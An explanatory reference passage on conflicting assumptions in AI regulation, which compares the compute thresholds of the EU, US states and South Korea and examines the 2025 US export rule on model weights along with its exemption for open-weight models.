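# Conflicting assumptions in AI laws, export controls and safety institute mandates

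## How to tell whether two policies rest on conflicting assumptions

Governments regulate artificial intelligence through separate laws, rules, orders, mandates and commitments, some of which appear to rest on conflicting assumptions about basic facts. For example, the European Union and the United States use different tests for which AI models are dangerous enough to need special rules. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its developer has used more than a fixed amount of computation to train it. Under US Executive Order 14409, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. A small model that is good at hacking could therefore fall under the US order but below the EU threshold, while the reverse could be true of a very large but mediocre model.

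Two rules may contradict each other or just do different jobs. If they can work only under assumptions that can't both be true, at least one of them is already failing, and we can know this without knowing what the facts are.

### The instruments and their vocabulary

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties according to the risk of an AI system's use. It also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the heaviest of these apply to models with systemic risk. California, New York and South Korea have passed laws that also use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer.

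The US Commerce Department requires licences to export advanced AI chips to certain countries, and it identifies them by technical definitions such as ECCN 3A090. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites that category as evidence that regulators can define AI hardware in a workable, if imperfect, way. The department went further in its 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which defined "frontier" AI by training compute and chip performance, according to *The LLM Mirage* (2026). A US export order of June 2026 covered two specific models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

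Some governments also run testing bodies. The American one is CAISSI (previously CAISI, and before that the US AI Safety Institute), a centre inside the standards agency NIST. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. AI companies have published voluntary commitments to add safeguards to a model or hold it back once it reaches specified levels of capability.

Most of these instruments depend on training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training consists of feeding it text and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. For an ordinary design, each fragment of training text requires about six operations per weight: two to make the prediction and four to work out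 the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of training text takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers can calculate this total before training starts, which is a large part of the measure's appeal to lawmakers.

An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone may download and run. Users of a closed model send requests to the developer or a licensed host and never hold the weights. A developer can monitor a closed model, repair its safeguards or switch it off, but can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's machine.

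An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do despite its safeguards. Testers might have a model attack a simulated company network and record how far it gets, or spend a week trying to persuade it to give instructions it normally refuses to give. A success shows that the ability exists, but a failure does not prove that it is absent, because better tools or prompts might have drawn it out.

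### What the study of policy coherence offers

Political scientists have studied clashes between policies under the name "policy coherence", the degree to which policies support, or at least do not undermine, one another's aims. Righettini and Lizzi (2022), in *How scholars break down "policy coherence"*, found 328 articles on it from 2000 to 2019, with interest rising after the United Nations adopted its Sustainable Development Goals in 2015. They still call the concept elusive, but some of the research offers useful tools for identifying conflicts between policies.

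May, Sapotichne and Workman (2006), in *Policy Coherence and Policy Domains*, compared 18 areas of American policy and found more coherence in those with a dominant congressional committee or a more heavily involved lead agency. AI rules start at a disadvantage because no single committee oversees the European Union, California and the US Commerce Department.

Other research examines how policy instruments accumulate. Michael Howlett and Jeremy Rayner wrote about designing multi-instrument strategies in 2007 and again in *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (2013). They distinguish three properties: consistency, when tools reinforce one another; coherence, when goals can logically coexist (a narrower sense than the one above); and congruence, when goals and tools support each other. They report that real policy mixes are often weak on all three, even when designed deliberately, and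 especially when built up over a long time. Governments add new instruments without repealing old ones. This process, called layering, usually produces conflicting goals and tools that work against each other. Layering persists because every old instrument benefits some people, who will often accept a new rule as long as the one they benefit from doesn't change.

Howlett and Rayner also describe drift, in which a policy stays the same while the world changes. Drift matters a good deal for AI because a compute threshold can keep the same wording for five years and end up covering quite different models.

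*Understanding Policy Coherence* (Nilsson, Zamparutti and colleagues, 2012) gives the most useful procedure for comparing particular policies. The analyst lists each policy's objectives, screens the policies against each other in a matrix with one cell per pair, and then studies the most important pairs closely. The analysis covers objectives, instruments and implementation. When Nilsson and colleagues compared EU renewable energy and regional funding policies with policies on matters such as biodiversity and water, they found that the objectives were often compatible. The conflicts came from the instruments and especially from how officials carried them out.

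The summary score in a screening matrix can also hide conflicts between individual policies. In *A qualitative look at the coherence between EU energy security and climate policies*, Nilsson, Strambo and Månsson scored each pair of policies from −2 to +2. Strategic fuel reserves and emissions cuts got −1, partly because carbon rules had helped to close refineries and push drivers towards diesel, which Europe then had to import. Gas transport and emissions cuts got +1, because both favour gas over coal. The average for the whole group was 0, so anyone who read only the summary would miss the conflict over fuel reserves.

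*Map the interactions between Sustainable Development Goals* (Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck, 2016) proposes a finer, seven-point scale for rating the influence of one goal on another.

| Score | Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | Indivisible | Success on one goal is part of success on the other | Ending discrimination against women, and women's full participation in leadership |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Directly helps the other goal | Electricity supply runs irrigation pumps |
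| +1 | Enabling | Makes progress on the other goal possible | Electric light lets children do homework at night |
| 0 | Consistent | No significant effect | Education for all, and ocean conservation |
| −1 | Constraining | Narrows the options for the other goal | Climate measures limit the choices for energy access |
| −2 | Counteracting | Clashes with the other goal | Higher consumption works against waste reduction |
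| −3 | Cancelling | Rules the other goal out | A fully protected nature reserve has no room for visitors |

Users of the scale are also asked to note whether an effect is reversible, whether it runs in both directions, how strong it is and how certain it is. Effects also depend on place. Bioenergy crops usually compete with food for land, but in the Nordic countries they gave farmers and forest owners extra markets and made them more resilient.

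### What it leaves out

These tools compare policies' aims and their effects on each other. This is still standard practice. CrossGov's *Assessing the level of policy coherence*, an online handbook for analysts, includes instructions for comparing objectives and measures side by side, but no step for checking whether the factual assumptions behind two policies could all be true at once.

Some studies of policy coherence come close to comparing assumptions. In *Understanding coherence between policy spheres*, Lenschow, Bocquillon and Carafa (2018) add the definition of the problem as a level of analysis. They describe how carbon capture and storage went from a marginal option to a central one after the EU's energy debate narrowed from sustainable development to climate change. Skovgaard, in *Policy coherence and organizational cultures*, studied two disputes between departments of the European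 Commission. One was about how much greenhouse gas cuts mattered, and it ended with one side imposing its view through the hierarchy. The other was about how instruments would work in practice, and the departments were able to talk it through and reach a joint solution. Two cases are thin evidence, but they suggest that factual disagreements between policies may be easier to resolve than disagreements about priorities.

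*Governing Trade-Offs and Building Coherence in Policy-Making for the 2030 Agenda* (Nilsson and Weitz, 2019) cites a UN principle that policies should be "coherent with one another and founded on true or well-established grounds". Coherence research has focused mostly on the first requirement, but the AI cases need to be assessed against both together.

### A test for conflicting premises

An embedded assumption is a claim about the world that must be roughly true for a policy to work as designed, whether or not the policy states it. One way to find it is to imagine that everybody follows the policy exactly and it still achieves nothing, then ask what would explain the failure. It is fairest to attribute to the policy the weakest assumption that would let it work. The EU's compute threshold, for example, assumes only that few of the most capable models fall below it, not that compute equals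 capability.

Write A for the set of circumstances in which one instrument works as designed, and B for the same set for another. Each pair then gets one of three verdicts:

- Conflict: A and B have nothing in common, so no state of the world justifies both instruments.
- Tension: A and B overlap, but only in a narrow range of cases.
- Difference of purpose: the instruments look contradictory only because they pursue different aims, and the facts could easily suit both.

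These verdicts are a working test made for this reference, not established terms. Because "narrow" leaves room for judgement, reasonable people will sometimes classify the same pair of policies differently.

Suppose a town beside a lake that freezes has two bylaws. One lets delivery trucks cross the ice on any day in January and February. The other forbids anyone to walk on the ice in those months until a warden has drilled a hole that morning and measured the thickness. If a truck needs 30 centimetres of ice and a person needs 10, the truck bylaw works only if the ice is never thinner than 30 centimetres, while the walking bylaw is useful only if the ice is sometimes thinner than 10. Both can't be true of the same winter, so the bylaws rest on conflicting assumptions. They would still score 0 on the seven-point scale, because neither interferes with the other.

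If the walking bylaw covered only the first five days of December and the truck bylaw began on 12 December, both would make sense in a winter when the ice thickens very fast in early December, but in hardly any other. The two bylaws would then be in tension rather than in contradiction. With the original dates, the town might instead restrict walkers to protect a skating rink's surface, with the warden checking how smooth the ice is. The walking bylaw would then imply nothing about thickness, and the apparent contradiction would come from a difference of purpose.

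The European and American rules on dangerous models look most like this last version. The AI Act's threshold depends on compute tracking general capability reasonably well, while the executive order depends on officials being able to tell how good a model is at cyber operations. Both assumptions could be true at once, and the order addresses a more specific danger. A sharper disagreement would arise if someone used either measure to declare a model safe in general.

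### Four assumptions to compare

Assumptions about how fast AI will advance are the hardest to spot. Any policy with a start date, a fixed number or a review period works only if AI advances at a certain pace. For example, a duty that begins in three years is of little use if the models that make it necessary arrive within one year.

Two policies may also differ in what they assume about the effect of open weights. A rule that limits who may obtain a model has an effect only while people cannot download an equally good one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens model weights more to encryption software, which spreads by copying, than to centrifuges, which inspectors can count. It concludes that governments should control chips, which remain physical objects. Someone could accept the same comparison and conclude the opposite, that a rule can help only before a model's release because nobody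 can recall a released file. The two sides disagree about whether an equivalent model would have become available anyway.

Some rules also use compute as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule is meant to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out the argument for this, which is that outsiders can detect, withhold and count compute far more easily than a model's capabilities or training data. The paper also criticizes current policies for assuming that hardware controls are technically feasible without showing that they are. The usual objection to the proxy is that training methods improve, so the same capability comes to need less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a hypothetical rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, and a threshold between those numbers would no longer cover it.

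*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that whoever has the most compute will stay ahead and can use the better models to build defences, so governing the moving frontier is enough. This is a decent defence of a threshold that moves, but a much weaker one of a fixed number in a statute, and it relies on the leaders actually using their advantage for defence. *The LLM Mirage* raises a different objection, that targeting systems, autonomous weapons and cyber operations can run on less restricted hardware, given efficient algorithms and well-chosen data. If so, the threshold covers the wrong models from the day it takes effect.

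That paper proposes live, adversarial testing as the remedy, which raises the question of whether evaluations are reliable. A rule that depends on test results works only if testers can find out what a model can do before somebody else does. Lawmakers who stop trusting compute as a basis for rules tend to turn to evaluations, but they have a reason to return to compute if they distrust evaluations too. A government that doubts both has very few other measures to write into law.

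### The case for leaving policies inconsistent

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that inconsistency is not always a fault. He began with an emergency landing he had experienced as a passenger. The rudder had failed in some way, and the pilot landed by using other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it is full of overlapping parts. He complained that public administrators instead wanted organisations whose units fit together exactly and never duplicate one another.

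The arithmetic supports his argument. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post that draws on Landau, calculates that a process of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time. If every step has a backup of the same quality, the chance that both fail at a given step drops to 1 in 10,000, and the whole process succeeds about 99% of the time. Overlap also exposes mistakes. The same post notes that the Pentagon was paying over $400 million for a rocket launch and could not tell that this was too much until SpaceX offered one for under $100 million.

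Jordan and Halpin (2006), in *The Political Costs of Policy Coherence*, object on political grounds to trying to rid government of incoherence, a project they call "too heroic". The Scottish Executive presented a unified rural policy, but they found a farming sector that carried on much as before and several publics with conflicting agendas. They argue that making one area of policy more coherent can make another less so, and they prefer bargaining and small steps.

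Applied to AI, this becomes an argument for hedging. Nobody knows how fast the technology will advance or how much open models will change, and if a government based every instrument on one forecast, they would all fail together if it were wrong. If one law suits slow progress and another suits fast progress, at least one works either way. This differs slightly from Landau's spare parts. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, Blanken and Lepore's study of military planning, separates "true redundancy" from "portfolio diversification", and varied assumptions about AI are a form of the latter.

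The hedge is a serious argument, but it works only if the instruments do not fail for the same reason. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. Engineers had thought this so unlikely that pilots learned to read the warning as an instrument fault. In 1996, the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because it could not handle a number that was too large. Control passed to an identical backup, which shut down milliseconds later over the same number.

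Suppose two AI laws each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both laws fail 1 time in 100. If half of each law's risk comes from a shared cause, both fail at least 1 time in 20. Laws in several jurisdictions share such a cause because they all rely on training compute. Their thresholds and duties may differ, but if compute stops tracking capability, the laws fail together, as the Ariane's computers did.

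The instruments must also not undo each other's work. Somebody who packs both an umbrella and sun cream has prepared for two forecasts that cannot both be right, but the item that turns out to be useless does no harm. Two policies in outright conflict can likewise be a sensible hedge. The lake town's bylaws are not a hedge, because on a morning of thin ice the warden keeps the walkers safe but the truck still falls through the ice. In a milder example that Howlett and Rayner, who accept that some redundancy is useful, take from earlier research, strict command-and-control regulation can spoil an attempt to win voluntary compliance from the same firms.

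Somebody also has to notice which assumption has turned out to be wrong. Downer points out that redundant machinery needs a further mechanism to judge which component to trust, and that this mechanism can fail too. In AI policy, the mechanism would have to be a legislature or an agency that checks each law's assumptions against events and repeals the laws that have stopped working. Layering makes this unlikely, because people who benefit from an old policy will accept a new one beside it far more readily than they will give up the old one.

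## One model under the compute thresholds of the EU, California, New York and South Korea

A developer who trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations and offers it in Europe has to notify the European Commission, because EU law presumes that models above 10²⁵ carry systemic risk. In California, New York and South Korea, the same model would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold for the rules on the most powerful systems. Whether this tenfold difference reflects a disagreement about which models are dangerous depends on what each threshold triggers and what the authorities can do about a model it misclassifies.

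### What 10²⁵ triggers in Europe

The EU's test for systemic risk is capability, and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the AI Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Act defines high impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but show how the Commission will enforce the Act, add that this bar rises as the best models improve.

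The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure. A provider (the Act's word for whoever puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results or forecasts of them. Safeguards don't count in favor of an exception, because the Commission considers a dangerous model with safeguards still dangerous. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides.

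The Commission can also designate a model that used less than 10²⁵, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark scores and the number of business users. A provider may ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can update the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without changing the rest of the AI Act. Fines became possible on 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

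The Commission's guidelines treat training compute above a much lower figure, 10²³ operations, as an indication that a model is "general-purpose", provided that it can also generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ operations therefore doesn't count, and neither does a system that only transcribes speech. The Commission chose 10²³ as typical for a model with about a billion parameters. In its own examples, however, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the line at 7.5 × 10²², while one with only 600 million is above it at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer used about eleven times as much training text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models over the line when the guidelines appeared.

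Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore train such a model further with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, without meeting the criterion. The Commission made the rule relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute on a bigger model. It admits that few modifications will meet the criterion for now.

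### Where 10²⁶ came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, so the order's drafters evidently didn't think one number suited every danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10²⁶ figure, and a federal export rule on model weights used it for a while.

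California's legislature first tried a compute threshold in SB 1047. The California State Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis lists a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, paired with a training cost of over $100 million, and a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

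As first signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, according to JD Supra. It also covered smaller models built from a frontier model's outputs if the compute cost more than $5 million. Legislators then amended the act to resemble California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they replaced the spending test with a test of annual revenue above $500 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended act defines a frontier model as a foundation model above the 10²⁶ compute threshold. Companies that only host or build on other companies' models are not frontier developers.

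South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations. The decree also adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. A developer whose system meets the threshold and all the other conditions must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life.

| Rule | Figure | What it triggers | Further conditions | Status in December 2026 |
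|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ | Indication that a model is general-purpose | Must generate language, or images or video from text | In use since 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | Provider can rebut it; Commission can designate smaller models | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| US Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | 10²³ for biological models | Revoked January 2025 |
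| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | "Frontier model" status | Heavier duties above $500 million revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | "Frontier model" status | Heavier duties from $500 million revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| South Korean decree | 10²⁶ | Risk-management duties | Advanced technology and serious potential effects | In force since January 2026 |

The California and New York laws depend much more on their compute thresholds than the EU's does. The EU presumption would apply to a dangerous model built with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission could designate one built with only 6 × 10²⁴. State officials have no comparable power. The state laws therefore work as designed only if almost no model capable of a catastrophe takes less than 10²⁶ operations, whereas the EU's can work as long as dangerous models below its threshold are few enough for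 the Commission to find one at a time.

California's legislators knew that their assumption might not last. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, although only the legislature can adopt them.

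### Where particular models fall

As noted earlier, training most language models takes about six operations per parameter for each "token", or fragment of training text. The Commission's guidelines use the same approximation. Two older models serve as examples.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the model inside the EU's systemic-risk tier but well below 10²⁶.

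DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. The unused parameters require no arithmetic, so the total for training on 14.8 trillion tokens is 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama scored about the same on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (88.5% and 88.6%), and DeepSeek-V3 scored far higher on a set of competition mathematics problems (90.2% to 73.8%). A company's tests of its own product deserve some suspicion, but Llama used more than ten times as much compute and, on the usual reading of a compute threshold, should be the more capable model. Even a tie would be hard to reconcile with the EU's threshold. The EU's presumption covered Llama but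 not DeepSeek-V3, which was released five months later and was about as good.

Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations arrived in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which would put it over every threshold in the table. Developers of leading closed models rarely publish the parameter and token counts needed for the formula, so outside estimates of these models' training compute are rough.

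The guidelines' other formula, which doesn't need those counts, multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. With the Commission's own figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (989 trillion operations a second, half of it used), a 2023-era cluster of 20,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days and 10²⁶ in just under four months.

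### Too low and too high at once

If training becomes g times more efficient every year, a capability that once took C operations takes C/gᵗ after t years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from models of 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halves about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. The estimated range is five to fourteen months, or g from 5.3 down to 1.8.

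EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If the central rate has held since then, a model with the same capability needs about 4.4 × 10²³ operations three years later. Even at the slow end of the range, it needs 1.7 × 10²⁴, about a sixth of the threshold. At the fast end it needs 6.8 × 10²², which is below the Commission's figure for classing a model as general-purpose. At the central rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations in 27 months. These estimates extrapolate the rate, and skill at predicting text is not the same as skill at hacking or biology.

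According to research cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute used to train frontier systems doubles about every six months, a 64-fold increase over three years. A threshold that once covered only a few leading models now also covers many less advanced ones. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months.

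A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models, as the EU's definition implies, should rise over time, while one meant to catch every model that can do a certain amount of damage should fall, because building such a model takes less compute each year. A single fixed number can't serve both purposes for long. In Europe, all the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, also supported a revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to set the threshold at 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

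The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April it had not committed to a change. The threshold in the July text was still 10²⁵.

### What the count leaves out

After a model's long first training run, developers use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, work through problems in steps or use software tools. California and the EU both count the compute this takes, but the amount is often small. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) looked at a range of such techniques and found that most raised benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model trained with 9 ×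 10²⁵ operations can therefore improve a good deal without reaching 10²⁶.

Compute used at inference, when people use the finished model, does not count toward the thresholds. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts, and a program can check the answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, without any further training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU Act, Order 14110 and Britain's emerging approach and found that none attached any obligation to inference. Ansari suggests that a system using more compute at inference might need only 10²⁴ training operations to reach a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶. This hundredfold reduction would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one, but it is an illustration rather than a measurement, and it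 would be smaller for tasks where answers are harder to check.

Distillation is probably the hardest problem for a compute rule. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's capability without repeating its training. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's compute total excludes the compute that trained the teacher. It includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, even those the developer discarded, unless the answers are publicly accessible.

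In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens written by a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the teacher needs about 8 × 10²³ operations to write them. Training the student takes another 1.8 × 10²³. The total is just under 10²⁴, about a tenth of the EU's threshold, although training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. If the developer used answers that were already public, the student's total would be 1.8 × 10²³.

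Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can produce very capable models. When DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained another company's 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. That model scored 72.6% on a demanding mathematics contest, while a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, scored only 47%. New York's original text would have covered some distilled models through its $5 million test, so the amendment that brought the state into line with California may have removed the only provision aimed at capable models that compute thresholds miss.

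Developers also report the figures themselves. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ when the actual total is 1.2 × 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that neither the EU nor the US has an independent technical means of checking a reported total.

### A first filter or a false comfort

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that compute correlates with capability, that developers can calculate it before training and outsiders can in principle verify it, and that using it as a threshold spares small developers the cost of testing. They don't claim that it measures danger. They think regulators should use it to decide which models to look at, then rely on evaluations and other evidence to decide what developers must do. The Commission takes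 a similar view in its guidelines, where it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but keeps it because nothing else is as easy to check.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is changing too quickly to support a rule. She cited small recent models that beat much larger older ones. In Ansari's summary of her view, the relationship is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute doesn't reliably mean more risk.

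Hooker's position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than it sounds, because Heim and Koessler accept that the correlation is loose and want other tests to follow the compute threshold. A false alarm is fairly easy to correct, at least in Europe, where the provider can contest it. A miss is worse, because the model never reaches the next stage, where it would be evaluated. Efficient training, distillation and heavy use of inference all produce misses. Hooker's evidence therefore weakens the case for a threshold that stands alone, like the American ones, more than the case for one backed by a power to designate models. Even in Europe, that power helps only if somebody at the Commission is already watching the smaller models.

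*The Governance Misspecification Problem* (2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this kind of failure governance misspecification. The technology changes, and the legislators' proxy stops tracking its target. Developers may all keep reporting on time even though the rule no longer covers the models that matter. Anyone can notice this only if the legislators were clear about the target. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, doubts that the EU was, and argues that "systemic risk" works less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. If Carey is right, compute in the AI Act is a proxy for another proxy, and it's hard to say what evidence would show that the 10²⁵ threshold had failed.

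Some critics would rather regulate companies than models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on the developer, such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. This would cover a large laboratory's distilled models as well as its giant ones, and the risks from how it guards its secrets or uses models internally. It would not cover a small company that distils a big company's model. The $500 million revenue test in California and New York is partly based on the same idea, but revenue is an odd choice when an AI company can raise and spend billions before it sells much. New York's abandoned test, which counted spending on compute, would have covered such a company sooner.

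Others want the trigger to be capability. The US executive order on covered frontier models already works that way for hacking, and a footnote in the Commission's guidelines allows for benchmarks as a future test of whether a model is general-purpose. Capability tests directly measure what regulators care about, but someone has to build and run them, and a developer can't know the results before training. Compute is the only one of these measures available in advance, which is a decent reason to keep it as one trigger among several.

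### Whether 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ conflict

On the three-way test, the European and American thresholds differ because the laws have different purposes. The Commission may be right that somebody should assess the model at 5 × 10²⁵, because systemic risk in the AI Act extends to effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and a middling model with enough users could have those effects. California may also be right to leave the same model alone, because SB 53 is about catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A low threshold does less harm in the EU than it would in a statute with no exit, because a provider can get out of the European category. South Korea's extra conditions make its rule narrower still, but they don't contradict either of the others.

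A more serious mismatch lies between two articles of the AI Act itself, rather than between two governments. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, and 10²⁵ FLOP was a sensible marker for those in 2023. By late 2026, the threshold matches the definition only if providers of most models between 10²⁵ FLOP and the frontier rebut the presumption that their models have such capabilities. A procedure meant for exceptions would then become routine.

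Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would ease that tension and match the thresholds in California and New York. It would also leave more models below the threshold, including efficient and distilled ones that may be as capable as those above it. The EU would then rely more on the Commission to identify those models, whereas California and New York have not assigned anyone to do so.

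## The 2025 US rule on model weights and its exemption for open models

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to export controls on trained models. An American company would need a licence to sell the weights of a closed model above the threshold to a firm in Brazil, and officials would normally refuse one. But the company could post the same weights on the internet without permission, and anyone in Brazil or China could then download them.

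Commerce officials deliberately exempted open-weight models. Their reasons depended on how these models compared with closed ones at the time, and the difference has since shrunk.

### What needed a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced controls on model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The rule created a new category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, counting any later fine-tuning. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes these as the first export controls on model weights.

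Officials would refuse licences for most of the world by default. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied places, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, got an exception. They could keep weights in most other countries if they met security conditions, but not in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. It placed no new limits on remote use, so the Brazilian firm could still send questions to the model over the internet.

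The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights because they are the expensive part of a model, taking thousands of advanced chips several months to produce at this scale. Designs and code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards more easily and send copies anywhere, so the effects of a single theft could be permanent. Officials did not control smaller models because data centres around the world already stored them and foreign developers offered them too. Government experts expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier.

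### Why publication removed the control

US export law generally doesn't apply to information that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is not subject to the rules once its owner has made it public without restricting further sharing, for example through libraries, open conferences or unlimited distribution. The Diffusion rule applied this exclusion to weights, and its guidelines for data centres added that nothing in them should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code", according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

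The exclusion has exceptions for some encryption software and for computer files used to manufacture guns, so Commerce could have tried to add one for weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post (not the paper of the same name), overstates the case law when it argues that the First Amendment was an obstacle because courts treat code as speech and apply the strictest test to any ban on publishing it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but it applied a less demanding test because code is functional as well as expressive. The court did not consider whether billions of numbers produced by training are speech at all.

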